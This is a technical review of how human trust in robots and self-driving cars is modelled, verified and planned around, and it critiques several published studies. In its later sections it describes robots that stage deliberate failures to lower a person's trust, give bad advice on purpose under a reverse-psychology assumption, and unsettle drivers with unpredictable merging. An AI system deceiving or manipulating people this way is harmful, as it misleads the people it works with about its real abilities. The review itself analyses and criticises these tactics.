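The formula requires that whenever the car is broken, the driver will eventually become certain of it with probability at least 0.95. The fragment covers only permanent faults, which excludes sensors that recover when the rain stops. The algorithm runs two copies of the model that give the driver the same observations, but the fault never occurs in the second copy. It then looks for parts of the model where the driver could never tell the two copies apart.

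The belief must reach exactly 1, and a threshold of 0.99 is not allowed. If the sensors are permanently dirty, a driver who has seen five failures in a row is 99.4% sure of it, but no number of failures makes the driver certain. So the requirement would be false even though the driver knows enough to take over.

A designer who wants to limit over-trust would check a formula such as `P<0.05 [ F (rely & overtrust) ]`, where `overtrust` is the formula that compares the driver's trust with the car's actual chance of success. This is outside the single-agent fragment because trust appears inside a probability operator, and outside the almost-sure fragment because the trust threshold is below 1. A version with time limits throughout is in the bounded fragment if that fragment's rule about X is relaxed. The bounded fragment therefore seems to be the only one of the three that is much use for checking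 calibration, and Huang and colleagues also consider it the most practical basis for a tool.

### What a shorter memory changes

A limited memory would make the problem decidable and let a modeller use an ordinary model checker. For example, if a driver remembers only whether each of the last three incidents was a success or a failure, there are eight possible memories. The modeller can work out the driver's trust for each one, write the result as a label, and use PRISM to calculate how often the label `overtrust` applies.

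Limiting the driver's memory can greatly change the answer. Suppose the sensors are permanently dirty, so the car succeeds half the time, and the driver starts from the earlier 95% confidence that they are clean and sees every outcome. With perfect memory, failures accumulate and over-trust disappears in the long run. If the driver remembers only the last three incidents, trust is at least 0.85 whenever at most one of them was a failure, which remains true half the time however long the driver uses the car. With a memory of ten incidents, the driver over-trusts the car when at most three were failures, which happens 17% of the time. Assuming perfect memory could therefore make a dangerous car look safe in the long run.

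### Simulation instead of exhaustive checking

In 2019, Huang and colleagues called a model checker for PRTL* a natural next step. It is unclear whether anyone had built one by late 2026. Later tools from the Oxford group are designed for related problems instead.

Maciej Olejnik, who helped develop PRTL*, used simulation in the Oxford thesis *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, deposited in 2022. The thesis uses WebPPL, a language for programs that make random choices. These programs can simulate what agents do or use Bayesian inference to estimate the agents' characteristics from data. Simulated runs have a fixed length, so undecidability is not an obstacle, but they give estimates instead of proofs.

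Besides money, the agents may care about another agent's trust or their own guilt. *webppl cognitive agents*, a software library for such games, gives each agent a set of weights on these rewards, a discount for future rewards and a limit on how far ahead it looks. Another parameter, α, sets how rational the agent is. At α = 0 it acts at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best action.

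In the standard form of this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of α times its expected utility. With Kuipers's payoffs, sharing is worth 25 to Bob and keeping is worth 20, so he shares with probability 0.5 if α is 0, 0.62 if α is 0.1 and 0.99 if α is 1. If he cared only about money, sharing would be worth 20 and keeping 40, and he would share with probability 0.12 if α is 0.1. The probability of sharing changes gradually with the payoffs instead of jumping at a threshold, which seems closer to how people behave than PRTL*'s guards. However, every available action has some chance of happening, so a requirement that an agent never does something it is able to do will always fail.

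Agents can't see each other's mental states, so the modeller supplies a heuristic for estimating them. For example, Bob might raise his estimate of Alice's trust each time she invests. Each agent also has beliefs about the others' weights and updates those beliefs after seeing what the others do. The library can estimate an agent's characteristics from recorded behaviour, which addresses a gap in PRTL*, where the modeller has to supply the preference functions.

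Olejnik tested the framework on people playing the trust game against a specially built bot, with players randomly assigned to be the investor or the recipient. The tool predicted what people did as well as state-of-the-art methods, and in some circumstances better. This is more evidence about people than there is for PRTL*. The model also represents prior beliefs and how one player's actions affect the other, which Olejnik says competing approaches do not. Olejnik also applied the tool to synthetic cases, but these show only that it can reproduce a pattern of behaviour, not that people behave that way for the reasons in the model.

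The experiment also provides little evidence about trust in a robot's ability. A bot in the trust game can always return the money, so a player only has to judge whether it will. A driver behind a stopped truck also has to judge whether the car can get past, and a model that predicts investments well may predict that judgement badly.

### Payoffs that depend on expectations

PRISM-games extends PRISM to games with several players. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) added psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on what players expected to happen as well as on what they did.

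For example, suppose keeping the $40 makes Bob feel guilty, which reduces its value to him by $30 times the probability he thinks Alice assigned to his sharing. If she was certain he would share, keeping is worth only $10 to him, so he shares for $20. If she expected nothing, keeping is worth the full $40, so he keeps the money. Both outcomes are equilibria, so Alice's trust can lead Bob to do what she expected. In a third equilibrium, Bob shares with probability 2/3, which makes keeping worth $20, the same as sharing.

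In all three, Alice's expectation matches Bob's behaviour, because a psychological equilibrium requires every player's beliefs to be correct. Over-trust about what another player will do is therefore impossible in equilibrium, so the tool can't measure it. The tool can help a designer find correct expectations that would keep unsafe behaviour going.

In one case study, a pedestrian decides whether to jaywalk in front of a car that can slow down or keep its speed. The pedestrian's fear of a penalty grows with the probability of crossing, multiplied by a constant μ. At μ = 2, one equilibrium has the car slowing down with probability 3/4 and the pedestrian crossing with probability 1/2, so the pedestrian crosses in front of a car that has not slowed in one of every eight encounters. At μ = 5, in the only equilibrium, the pedestrian waits and the car keeps its speed. The payoffs imply that the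 change happens at μ = 4, but a city could use this number only if the payoffs described real pedestrians.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also let the car and pedestrian meet repeatedly. Counters record how often the car has slowed and the pedestrian has waited, and an attention coefficient sets the chance that each counter changes. With more attention, the pedestrian crossed less often on average. This trend is tentative because many equilibria are possible, and the result for each setting is an average over ten experiments with equilibria chosen at random.

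The model needs the counters because the tool restricts beliefs. A payoff in one state can depend only on what players expect in that state, not on what they expected earlier, and players don't update their beliefs during the game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave belief updating to future work. For now, a modeler has to represent a driver's loss of trust after a failure by lowering a counter.

The computations are also slow. The repeated crossing game with ten rounds has 506 states and took up to about a minute. For each state, the tool has to consider every combination of actions that the players might mix between. Two players with two actions each have nine such combinations, while three players with five actions each have nearly 30,000.

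### Trust shared by groups

Trust logics without probabilities are easier to check. Drawel and colleagues' logic TCTL describes one agent's trust in another. *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) replaces it with a logic called BT, which also covers groups and chains of agents.

The new logic, BT, addresses a flaw in TCTL. In TCTL, Ana can trust a robot to deliver medicine only while the medicine is undelivered. So if she trusts the robot to deliver the medicine, she also trusts it to bring about a state in which she doesn't trust it to deliver the medicine. This makes nested statements, such as those about Ana's trust in Ben's trust, unreliable. BT drops the condition that the task must be unfinished. As a result, agents in BT trust each other to bring about things that are always true, which seems harmless in practice.

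BT has three operators for trust beyond a single pair:

- Everyone trust holds if each member of a group trusts the robot to do the task.
- Distributed trust combines what members trust separately. If Ana trusts the robot to reach the ward, and Ben trusts that if it reaches the ward it will deliver the medicine, then together they have distributed trust that it will deliver the medicine.
- Propagated trust passes along a chain. If Ana trusts Ben to trust the robot with the delivery, she has propagated trust in the robot.

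To check a BT formula, an algorithm translates the model and the formula into CTL, a temporal logic without probabilities. Wherever an agent's trust links one state to another, the translation adds an extra state between them, labelled to identify the agent. The new model is less than three times the size of the old one.

The extra states also carry a marker that distinguishes them from real events. An earlier translation for TCTL added the links as if they were ordinary time steps, so a formula about what could happen next might be true in the translated model but false in the original. A checker could therefore have declared a system safe because of a step that existed only in the translation.

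BT is easier to check than PRTL* because trust in BT has no degrees and the checker doesn't have to calculate it from a history of observations. The drawback is clearest in long chains, because trust never weakens as it passes from person to person. If each of five links in a chain were 90% reliable and independent, the whole chain would be only 59% reliable, but in BT the last person would trust the robot as fully as the first.

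## Robots that plan with an estimate of human trust

A model checker uses a model of trust before a robot starts work, but a robot can also use one while it works. The robot estimates a person's trust from their actions and uses the estimate to plan its next action. Because the robot cannot observe trust directly, these planners usually treat the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which trust is part of the state.

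### Clearing a table

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen and colleagues, presents a planner called the trust-POMDP. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person watching either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team scores points for each object:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
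|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model has seven levels of trust, the linear update rule described earlier, and a rule for when people step in. This last rule converts trust into b, the chance of success that the person gives the robot with that object. The person lets the robot continue with probability

The formula is S( b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure ), where S is the same function as in OPTIMo's takeover rule.

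Suppose b is 0.9 for a person with high trust and 0.5 for a person with low trust, whatever the object. The person with high trust lets the robot take the glass with probability 0.86 and a bottle with probability 0.71. For the person with low trust, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.62. If the robot starts from even odds, its estimate that trust is high rises to 0.95 when the person lets it take the glass, but only to 0.53 when the person lets it take a bottle. The robot therefore learns most about trust from the objects that would be worst to drop.

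The planner searches for the policy with the most expected points over the whole task. Gaining trust scores no points, so the robot builds trust only when doing so raises the expected total.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the task online. These data give only weak evidence that trust affects when people step in. Adding trust to the decision rule improved the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37, but it also added at least three parameters, so the improvement would not be significant in a standard likelihood-ratio test.

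The experiments compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" planner that ignores trust. The myopic robot went for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The robot never failed under either planner.

| Trust-POMDP compared with myopic | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Gain in points (Cohen's d) | 0.4 (p = 0.006) | 1.5 (p = 0.004) |
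| Drop in interventions, can | 54% | 100% |
| Drop in interventions, glass | 31% | 71% |

Because the robot always succeeded and an intervention scored zero, the points mainly measure how rarely people intervened. Trust ratings followed a similar course under both planners, so the gain came from leaving the glass until trust had risen, not from ending with more trust. The experiments did not test a fixed rule of starting with the least risky object, which would have produced much the same order. They show that the order of tasks matters, but not that the robot needs a running estimate of trust.

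The 20 people who interacted with the real robot also gained more trust from successes in the first two steps than from later ones. When Chen and colleagues refitted the model to allow for this, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth.

### When the robot is likely to fail

Chen and colleagues then studied over-trust by giving a simulated robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. If the person lets the robot try, the team loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so it does better if the person steps in. The best policy is for the robot to reach for the glass first, because trust is lowest then and the person is most likely to stop it.

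They next allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The new policy uses the can as a test. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot goes for the glass without staging any failures. If the person lets it continue, the robot drops bottles on purpose to lower trust before it reaches for the glass. (One passage in the paper swaps the two cases, apparently by mistake.)

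Dropping all three bottles lowers the score by at most 0.9 points. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. At the original value of one point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points, which may be why the researchers lowered the value.

A policy that maximised trust instead of points did worse, averaging −1.67 points against −1.33 over 10,000 simulated runs each. The difference is statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with enough simulated runs, but it is small (d = 0.1). The trust-maximising robot also reaches for the glass first, which protects trust because a person who steps in never sees the robot drop the glass.

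So maximising trust did harm performance, though only slightly and only in simulation. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people.

### Choosing a route

Sheng and colleagues applied the same approach to route planning for cars. They first showed 100 people online a series of videos of nine incidents in which a car met a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. People said whether they would take over, watched the result and rated their trust. Here trust clearly helped to predict takeovers, improving the log-likelihood from −446.83 to −359.37.

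For ethical reasons, no video showed a crash or near-crash, so the resulting model is based on data about trust after successes and takeovers, but not after failures.

The planner earns 3 points when the car handles a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle, 1 for a truck and 5 for an empty stretch of road. It earns nothing when the driver takes over. It chose a route with a truck, an empty stretch, an obstacle and a pedestrian, in that order. A baseline planner, which predicted takeovers from the type of incident alone, chose a route with the pedestrian first and the truck last. Both routes earn 11 points if the driver never takes over.

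Twenty-two people then drove in a moving simulator, 11 on each route. Those on the trust-based route scored more points (F(1,20) = 9.14, p < 0.01), and their average trust was generally higher. Their trust rose as they passed the truck and drove along the empty stretch, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, even though the car could handle both.

The baseline was easy to beat because it ignores the order of incidents. It should therefore rate the two routes as equally good, and it put the pedestrian first only by chance. The car also never failed, so every takeover was disuse, and a planner that discourages takeovers was bound to do well. The study gives no evidence about a car whose driver ought to take over.

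Sheng and colleagues also used PRISM to compute trade-offs between trust and other aims. The shortest route differed from the route with the highest trust on arrival, and a third route balanced length and trust. Drivers might reasonably object to a longer trip meant to increase their trust in the car.

### Trust as part of the requirement

In both planners, trust matters only through its effect on the score. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes trust in the requirements the plan must meet. In its example, a car must visit intersections G, J and L of a small town in that order. The driver's trust, on a scale of 1 to 7, must never fall below 2. When the car reaches L, the probability that trust is 6 or 7 must be at least 0.5.

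They write this in syntactically co-safe linear distribution temporal logic (scLDTL). "Co-safe" means that any run satisfying a formula does so within finitely many steps, so the logic has no "always" operator. "Distribution" means that formulas can refer to the robot's belief state. State predicates such as `atL` describe the car's position, while belief predicates describe the belief state. For example, `high` is true when the total probability of levels 6 and 7 is above 0.5. If levels 4 to 7 have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, then `high` is true because levels 6 and 7 add up to 0.6.

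These predicates describe the car's belief about the driver, unlike PRTL*, which describes what a driver believes about a car. In the example above, `high` is true even though there is a 10% chance that the driver's trust is only 4.

To find a policy, Yu and colleagues first translate the formula into an automaton that records progress. For the three visits, its states are "nothing yet", "G visited", "G then J visited" and "finished". It reaches "finished" only if the car is at L while `high` is true.

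They then combine the automaton with the POMDP. Each state of this product model consists of the car's position, its belief about trust, the predicates that are currently true and the automaton's state. The problem is now to maximise the probability of reaching "finished".

The value of a product state is the highest probability of finishing from that state. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on this value. The upper bound starts at 1 everywhere, and the lower bound starts at 1 in finished states and 0 elsewhere. For each action, an update averages the bounds of the states the action might lead to. It then keeps the highest average. There are infinitely many beliefs, so point-based value iteration updates only a sample of those that the car can reach. Yu and colleagues set the algorithm to stop once the bounds for the starting state were within 0.01 of each other.

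### What is guaranteed and what is approximated

Yu and colleagues state in two theorems that the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of finishing in the product model, and that this probability lies between the computed bounds. The policy is approximate, but the gap between the bounds limits how far it can be from the best policy.

The gap may never close, however. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* that point-based methods rely on discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, to guarantee convergence. The probability of eventually finishing is not discounted, so the search can loop for ever. Adding a discount gives wrong answers. In one benchmark, a standard solver with a discount factor of 0.99 returned bounds of 0.33 and 0.38, when the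 true probability was about 0.78. Finding the best policy for such problems is undecidable in general.

Belief predicates also rule out a shortcut that standard point-based methods use for upper bounds. These methods draw a straight line between the upper bounds at two beliefs and use it for the beliefs in between. This is valid for an ordinary POMDP, whose value never rises above such a line. Suppose, though, that the car is at L and needs only `high` to finish. The value is 0 if high trust has probability 0, and 1 if it has probability 1, so the line gives 0.6 at a probability of 0.6. But `high` is already true there, so the true value is 1 and the line is not an upper bound.

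The first theorem also fails for some predicates about trust. At every step, the product model makes a new random draw from the current belief to decide whether each state predicate is true. Suppose a driver's trust never changes and is high with probability 0.5. The probability that it is ever high is 0.5, but two independent draws give 0.75, and many draws give nearly 1. The example avoids this problem because its state predicates describe only the car's position.

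The published rule for updating the car's estimate of trust is also a problem, because it averages over all the observations the car might have made instead of using the one it did make. In the earlier delivery example, the estimated probability that trust was high fell from 0.61 to 0.30 if the person chose manual control and rose to 0.80 otherwise. Averaging would leave it at 0.61 either way. If the software follows the published rule, takeovers have no effect on the car's estimate of trust.

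### A clause that imposes nothing

The example's formula does not express the requirement that trust must never be too low. In the notation used earlier, it is

`!low U (F (atG & F (atJ & F (atL & high))))`

The formula "a until b" requires a only at the steps before b becomes true. Here b is an "eventually" formula, so if the car is going to make its three visits and end with high trust, b is already true at the first step. The requirement that trust not be low therefore never applies. In general, "a until eventually c" is equivalent to "eventually c".

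The definition of `low` has a separate mistake. The predicate is true only when 1 minus the probability of trust level 1 is negative, which would require a probability above 1, so it would never be true even in a correct formula. Both mistakes appear in the 2023 preprint and the published version.

The formula is also less strict than the phrase "when the car reaches L" suggests. If the trust estimate is too low when the car arrives at L, the car can still satisfy the formula by leaving, driving around until the estimate rises, and coming back.

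All three problems can be fixed within the logic by nesting the "until" operators:

`!low U (atG & (!low U (atJ & ((!low & !atL) U (atL & !low & high)))))`

Each "until" now covers one leg of the trip, so `!low` must hold at every step from the start to L. With the added `!atL`, only the first arrival at L after J counts. The modeller must also redefine `low`, for instance as a probability above 0.1 that trust is at level 1.

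Yu and colleagues computed maximum probabilities of 0.836 for this requirement and 0.729 for a similar one with different intersections. These are the probabilities of making the visits and ending with high trust. With the repaired formula, both values could be lower but not higher.

### The driving-simulator study

Twenty-one undergraduates tested the policies in a driving simulator. Each took four trips. For each of the two requirements, one trip followed the computed trust-aware route and another followed the shortest route. The order varied between participants. They could take over driving at any incident, and they reported their trust from time to time with buttons on the steering wheel. If the car had not arrived after 20 intersections, it took the shortest way to the destination.

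On the trust-aware routes, 18 of the 21 participants satisfied the first requirement and 17 satisfied the second. Yu and colleagues say this validates the approach because the observed rates, 0.857 and 0.810, are above the computed 0.836 and 0.729. But the 95% confidence interval for the first rate is roughly 0.65 to 0.95, so the result is compatible with a wide range of predictions. Success also depended partly on the car's estimate of trust, so these counts do not show how many drivers reported a 6 or 7 at the end.

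The comparison with the shortest route is weaker still. The success rate was 0.85 on the trust-aware routes and 0.775 on the shortest ones, and average trust was 4.60 against 4.39. Yu and colleagues report no significance test. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 35 successes in 42 trips is a rate of 0.83. The reported rates fit 34 and 31 successes in 40 trips, so one participant may be missing. A difference of three trips could easily be chance. Even if drivers succeeded three times on the trust-aware route where they failed on the shortest, and the reverse never happened, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25.

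The researchers also observed that seeing the car handle the same incident several times did not always raise trust, and that trust was hard to rebuild after it had stayed low for a long time. If the second observation holds more widely, it is a good reason to want a working clause about low trust.

### Why a floor on trust is not enough

Even the repaired formula only sets minimum levels of trust. A planner can satisfy it by making the driver trust the car too much.

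The driver in the eight-state chain relies on the car with probability 0.3 when trust is low and 0.9 when it is high. Trust starts low, and each time the driver relies on the car and it succeeds, trust becomes high with probability 0.5. The car can reach its destination by an empty road or by a road with five oncoming trucks, which it always handles successfully. The empty road leaves trust low. After five trucks, trust is high with probability 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 0.56, so only the road with trucks meets a requirement that trust end up high with probability above 0.5.

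Suppose the next incident is hard, and the car succeeds 60% of the time and the driver 90%. After the empty road, the driver relies on the car with probability 0.30, and the chance of getting through safely is 0.81. After the trucks, these probabilities are 0.63 and 0.71. Planning to meet the requirement therefore leads to the more dangerous route, because the driver learned nothing about hard incidents from the trucks.

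A designer can add an upper limit that applies only where the car is likely to fail. This means replacing `!low` throughout the repaired formula with

`!low & (!unfit | !high)`

where `unfit` labels those stretches of road. The final `high` must then apply only if L is a place the car can handle. The planner would have to avoid unfit roads while trust is high, or find a way to lower trust first.

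Yu and colleagues could not have checked such a limit with their data. They took their trust model from Sheng and colleagues, so their study provides no evidence of its own about how far a failure lowers trust.

### Controllers that influence people on purpose

A robot that plans with a model of trust may benefit from keeping trust low. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. It compares the assumption that people with low trust ignore the advice and use their own judgement with the assumption that they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

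Under the second assumption, that people who don't follow the advice do the opposite, the robot's best policy includes bad advice. If trust is 0.2, the person follows the advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time, so a robot that wants the person to wear the gear should advise against it. When a threat turns up, the advice looks wrong, so trust stays low and the strategy keeps working. This assumption comes from research on how people treat each other, so it may not apply to robots.

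Guo, Shi and Yang's remedy for this kind of manipulation is to give the robot a bonus for actions that raise trust. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* takes a similar approach and keeps the resulting loss in task performance below a limit set by the designer. In its simulations, a higher limit led the robot to give honest advice at lower levels of trust. But a bonus for gaining trust doesn't depend on whether the robot deserves that trust, so it could encourage over-trust.

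*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, July 2026) presents a controller for a robot car that repeatedly has to merge into a person's lane. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way stop letting it in. BAIT influences real drivers by estimating how defensive they think the car is, from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive), and planning manoeuvres that change this view.

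It weighs an influence cost against a trust cost. With the published weights, and uncertainty measured in bits, the costs are:

| Driver's view of the car | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it will give way | 1.0 | 0 |
| Thinks either is equally likely | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Sure it will push in | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The influence cost is therefore low, and the trust cost high, when the driver can't tell what the car will do. Trust here means little more than predictability, so a car that always pushes in has nearly as low a trust cost as one that always gives way.

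In a simulator study, 30 people each drove through 20 merges with each of three versions of the car's planner. One version minimised only the trust cost, and another only the influence cost. The third switched from the trust cost to the influence cost when the car's merges often failed or the driver seemed to expect the car to give way.

| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Trust only | Switching | Influence only |
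|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Discomfort | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The switching version held drivers back significantly more than the trust-only version, and about as much as the influence-only version (p = 0.811). Mun and colleagues call the switching and influence-only versions equally effective, but a non-significant difference among 30 people does not prove that they are. Participants trusted the switching version more than the influence-only version (p = 0.013), though its median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale. They also found the switching version harder to anticipate than the trust-only version, with medians of 4 and 6 respectively.

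Mun and colleagues conclude from simulations that unpredictability, not assertiveness, makes drivers yield. This result follows partly from their programming the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure about the car. The study with people is better evidence that the method works, but it did not test an assertive, predictable car.

Drivers were asked whether the car behaved safely, and all three versions used the same limit on risk. The ratings alone cannot show whether the fall in median trust from 5 to 2 was justified. If the versions were equally safe, the fall was miscalibration caused by the controller. If unpredictable merging was more dangerous, drivers were right to trust the car less.

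### Correction or manipulation

One reason for a robot to influence trust on purpose is that it can't avoid affecting it. The order in which it does tasks raises or lowers trust, whether or not its planner accounts for this. People also trust machines that don't deserve it, and warnings often fail to change that. Chen and colleagues note that drivers may disregard Tesla's warnings because Autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles. Deliberately dropping a water bottle does little harm and can make a person watch when the robot handles the wine glass. The shared steering that the NTSB describes works on a similar principle.

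The strongest objection to staged failures is that they give people false evidence of the robot's ability. Suppose a person gives the robot a 0.9 chance of success with both the bottles and the glass, when its true chances are 1 with the bottles and 0.1 with the glass. After some staged drops, the person lowers both estimates to 0.4. The error about the glass has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.3, but the error about the bottles has grown from 0.1 to 0.6. The robot has improved its score by shifting error to the bottles, where mistakes matter less, but the total error is unchanged and the person's trust is no better calibrated.

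Staged failures also rely on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. A person who discovered that the robot drops bottles on purpose might stop treating any of its failures as evidence of what it can do, and the model's predictions would then be wrong.

It also matters whose interests the influence serves. The table-clearing robot and the person share a score, so saving a glass benefits both. BAIT's robot car competes with the driver for space in the lane, and it succeeds when the driver holds back. Making that driver uneasy does not correct a mistaken belief about the car's abilities, so it is manipulation in the ordinary sense, even if smoother merging benefits traffic as a whole.

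Starting with easy tasks is harder to judge. In the table-clearing experiments, it led people to trust a robot that could handle the glass, so their trust was justified. If the robot were likely to drop the glass, the same genuine successes with bottles would mislead people. A designer therefore can't approve the tactic in general, and has to check, for each task, whether people's beliefs about the robot match what it can do.

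The delivery study shows how easily a planner could fail that check. A planned follow-up would use the study's model to compute an optimal policy for managing trust and test whether it enhances trust. If the only aim is high trust, that policy will include the denials described earlier. Adding a limit on over-trust would rule some of them out, or a designer could remove denial from the robot's list of actions.

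Honest signals may make deception unnecessary. The table-clearing robot staged failures partly because it could not speak. A warning light that came on only for the glass would have shown people which object to watch without misleading them about the bottles. People might ignore the light, as drivers ignore warnings. Chen and colleagues did not compare a warning light with staged failures.

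## Trust in the planning of multi-robot missions

Each planner described so far involves one robot and one person. An operator who supervises several robots can't watch them all, so the system must decide which robot gets the most work and which gets the operator's help. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) uses a computed trust value for both decisions.

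In their scenario, robots on a surveillance mission must visit a set of destinations without hitting obstacles or each other. They know where the destinations are but discover the obstacles as they go. The planner divides the ground into cells and treats a cell as blocked even if an obstacle fills only a small part of it.

The task is a temporal-logic formula requiring that the robots together eventually visit every destination, that no robot moves into a cell where it has sensed an obstacle, and that robots that come close to each other wait or replan. To find a route, a robot uses the model checker NuSMV to check the claim that no route meets its part of the task. If the claim is false, NuSMV returns a counterexample, which is a route that meets that part of the task.

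The verified route can be much longer than necessary. If two obstacles in neighbouring cells have a gap between them, the planner routes the robot around both obstacles because it treats both cells as blocked. An operator looking through the robot's camera can see the gap and guide the robot through it with a few waypoints. Smaller cells would also reveal the gap, but make the planning problem much larger.

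### A trust value for each robot

The trust model combines Lee and Moray's time-series equation with OPTIMo. The expected trust in a robot at step t is

T(t) = A T(t−1) + B₁R(t) − B₂R(t−1) + C₁H(t) − C₂H(t−1) + D₁F(t) − D₂F(t−1),

where R is the robot's performance, H is the operator's performance, F is a penalty for faults, and the other letters are constants estimated from operators' data.

A robot's performance is its share of the obstacles the team has found and of the destinations the team has reached. Suppose the two shares count equally, and robot 1 has found 4 of the team's 10 obstacles and reached 2 of its 4 destinations. Robot 1's performance is 0.45. If robot 2 then reaches a destination, robot 1's performance falls to 0.40, although robot 1 did nothing wrong. A robot that crosses open ground also scores worse than one that keeps meeting obstacles.

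Wang and colleagues say their model assumes that trust in each robot evolves independently, but these shares link the robots. It is unclear whether people's trust works this way. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study of three patterns: trust in one machine may move trust in another closer to it, move it further away, or have no effect. The formula applies something like the second pattern to everyone.

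The operator's performance depends on workload γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises while the operator is helping a robot. Performance is 1 − γ for a robot the operator is not helping and 1 − γ^(s+1) for one the operator is helping, where s is the number of obstacles nearby. At a workload of 0.5, performance is 0.5 for a robot without help and 0.875 for a robot being helped near two obstacles. The reasoning is that people are most useful in cluttered places, but this also means that trust in a robot falls when the operator is busy with another one. This happened twice to robot 2 in the simulation described below.

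In the model, faults lower an operator's trust in a robot even if the operator chose the route. This assumes that all operators blame the robot for their own mistakes, but perhaps only some do.

The model then corrects the estimate using what the operator does and reports. Unlike OPTIMo, it treats an intervention as a sign of high trust. This makes sense only because operators are allowed to take control just when a robot asks to go through a gap, so they never need to rescue one. The estimate seems to measure how well the robot and operator are doing together more than how the operator assesses the robot.

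### Dividing the mission

Planning for all the robots at once quickly becomes impractical. On a grid of 100 cells, three robots have a million possible combinations of positions, while a robot planning alone has only 100 positions to consider. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the destinations among the robots, giving more to those with higher trust values, and update the division as trust changes.

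When robots meet, they exchange maps and plans and may trade destinations. Two robots could keep handing the same destination back and forth without either reaching it. To prevent this, the destinations are numbered, and the lowest-numbered current destination stays with its robot if that robot can reach it. Otherwise, it goes to the robot closest to it along the original route. Trust doesn't affect this assignment, but it can influence which robots get the other destinations.

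### Leaving the verified route

By default, every robot follows its verified route. The system compares each robot's most likely trust value with its value one step earlier. If any increase exceeds a threshold, the robot with the largest increase asks the operator to plan a route for it. The operator can refuse.

Here, people take over from a robot after gaining trust in it, because the shortcut is riskier and relies on the robot to sense obstacles and follow the waypoints. In most systems, they take over because they have lost trust. The trigger is odd because it depends on the change in trust, not its level. With a threshold of 0.05, a robot asks for a shortcut if trust in it rises from 0.20 to 0.26, but not if trust stays at 0.90.

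While the robot follows the operator's route, a monitor tracks its distance from known obstacles. If the robot gets too close, the system cancels that route and returns to verified planning. This follows the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a more capable but unverified one.

### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues prove that the robots eventually reach every destination, under four assumptions:

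- A path free of obstacles connects every pair of unblocked cells.
- Robots can communicate over more than the width of a cell.
- The operator takes control only when a robot asks, and gives it back in finite time.
- Every robot keeps acting, and each action ends in finite time.

The proof follows the lowest-numbered destination. Either its robot reaches it, or the destination passes to a robot with fewer steps left. The number of remaining steps can't keep falling forever, so some robot must arrive. The same argument then applies to the remaining destinations.

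The proof's assumptions do not involve trust, so it would still hold if random numbers replaced the trust values. The temporal logic establishes that the routes meet the task requirements in the model. The trust value only influences who goes where and who asks for a shortcut. The proof does not show that these choices are good or that the value matches anyone's trust.

The guarantee also has no time limit, so it would allow a surveillance mission to finish a week late. The formula doesn't require the robots to visit the destinations in a particular order either.

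A robot may have no verified path to follow when control returns to the verified planner. The shortcut runs through cells that the planner treats as blocked, and the robot may be in one of them when the monitor intervenes. The first assumption guarantees paths only between unblocked cells.

Wang and colleagues also say that the monitor prevents all collisions with obstacles, but their simulated robots can change speed instantly. A real robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so a monitor that intervened 1 metre from an obstacle would be too late. Wang's final report to the US Air Force, *Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2020), describes later control laws for more realistic models of wheeled robots and quadrotor drones.

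### One simulated mission

The main demonstration has one operator, three simulated robots and seven destinations. It starts with a training session of about two and a half minutes, which provides the data for the trust model.

At step 124, after all three robots had reached their first destinations, robot 3's trust value rose enough for it to ask for help. The operator planned a route, but robot 3 ran into an unknown obstacle at step 246. Its trust value fell, and it gave one destination to robot 1, whose trust value had risen most. At step 366, robot 1 asked for help and got through a gap. Robot 2 never left its verified routes. The robots had reached every destination by step 572.

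This shows that the parts of the system work together and that the mission continues after a shortcut fails. Wang and colleagues report no run of the same mission without trust values or shortcuts, so it is unclear whether trust improves the mission. One of the two shortcuts failed, so the shortcuts may not have saved time overall.

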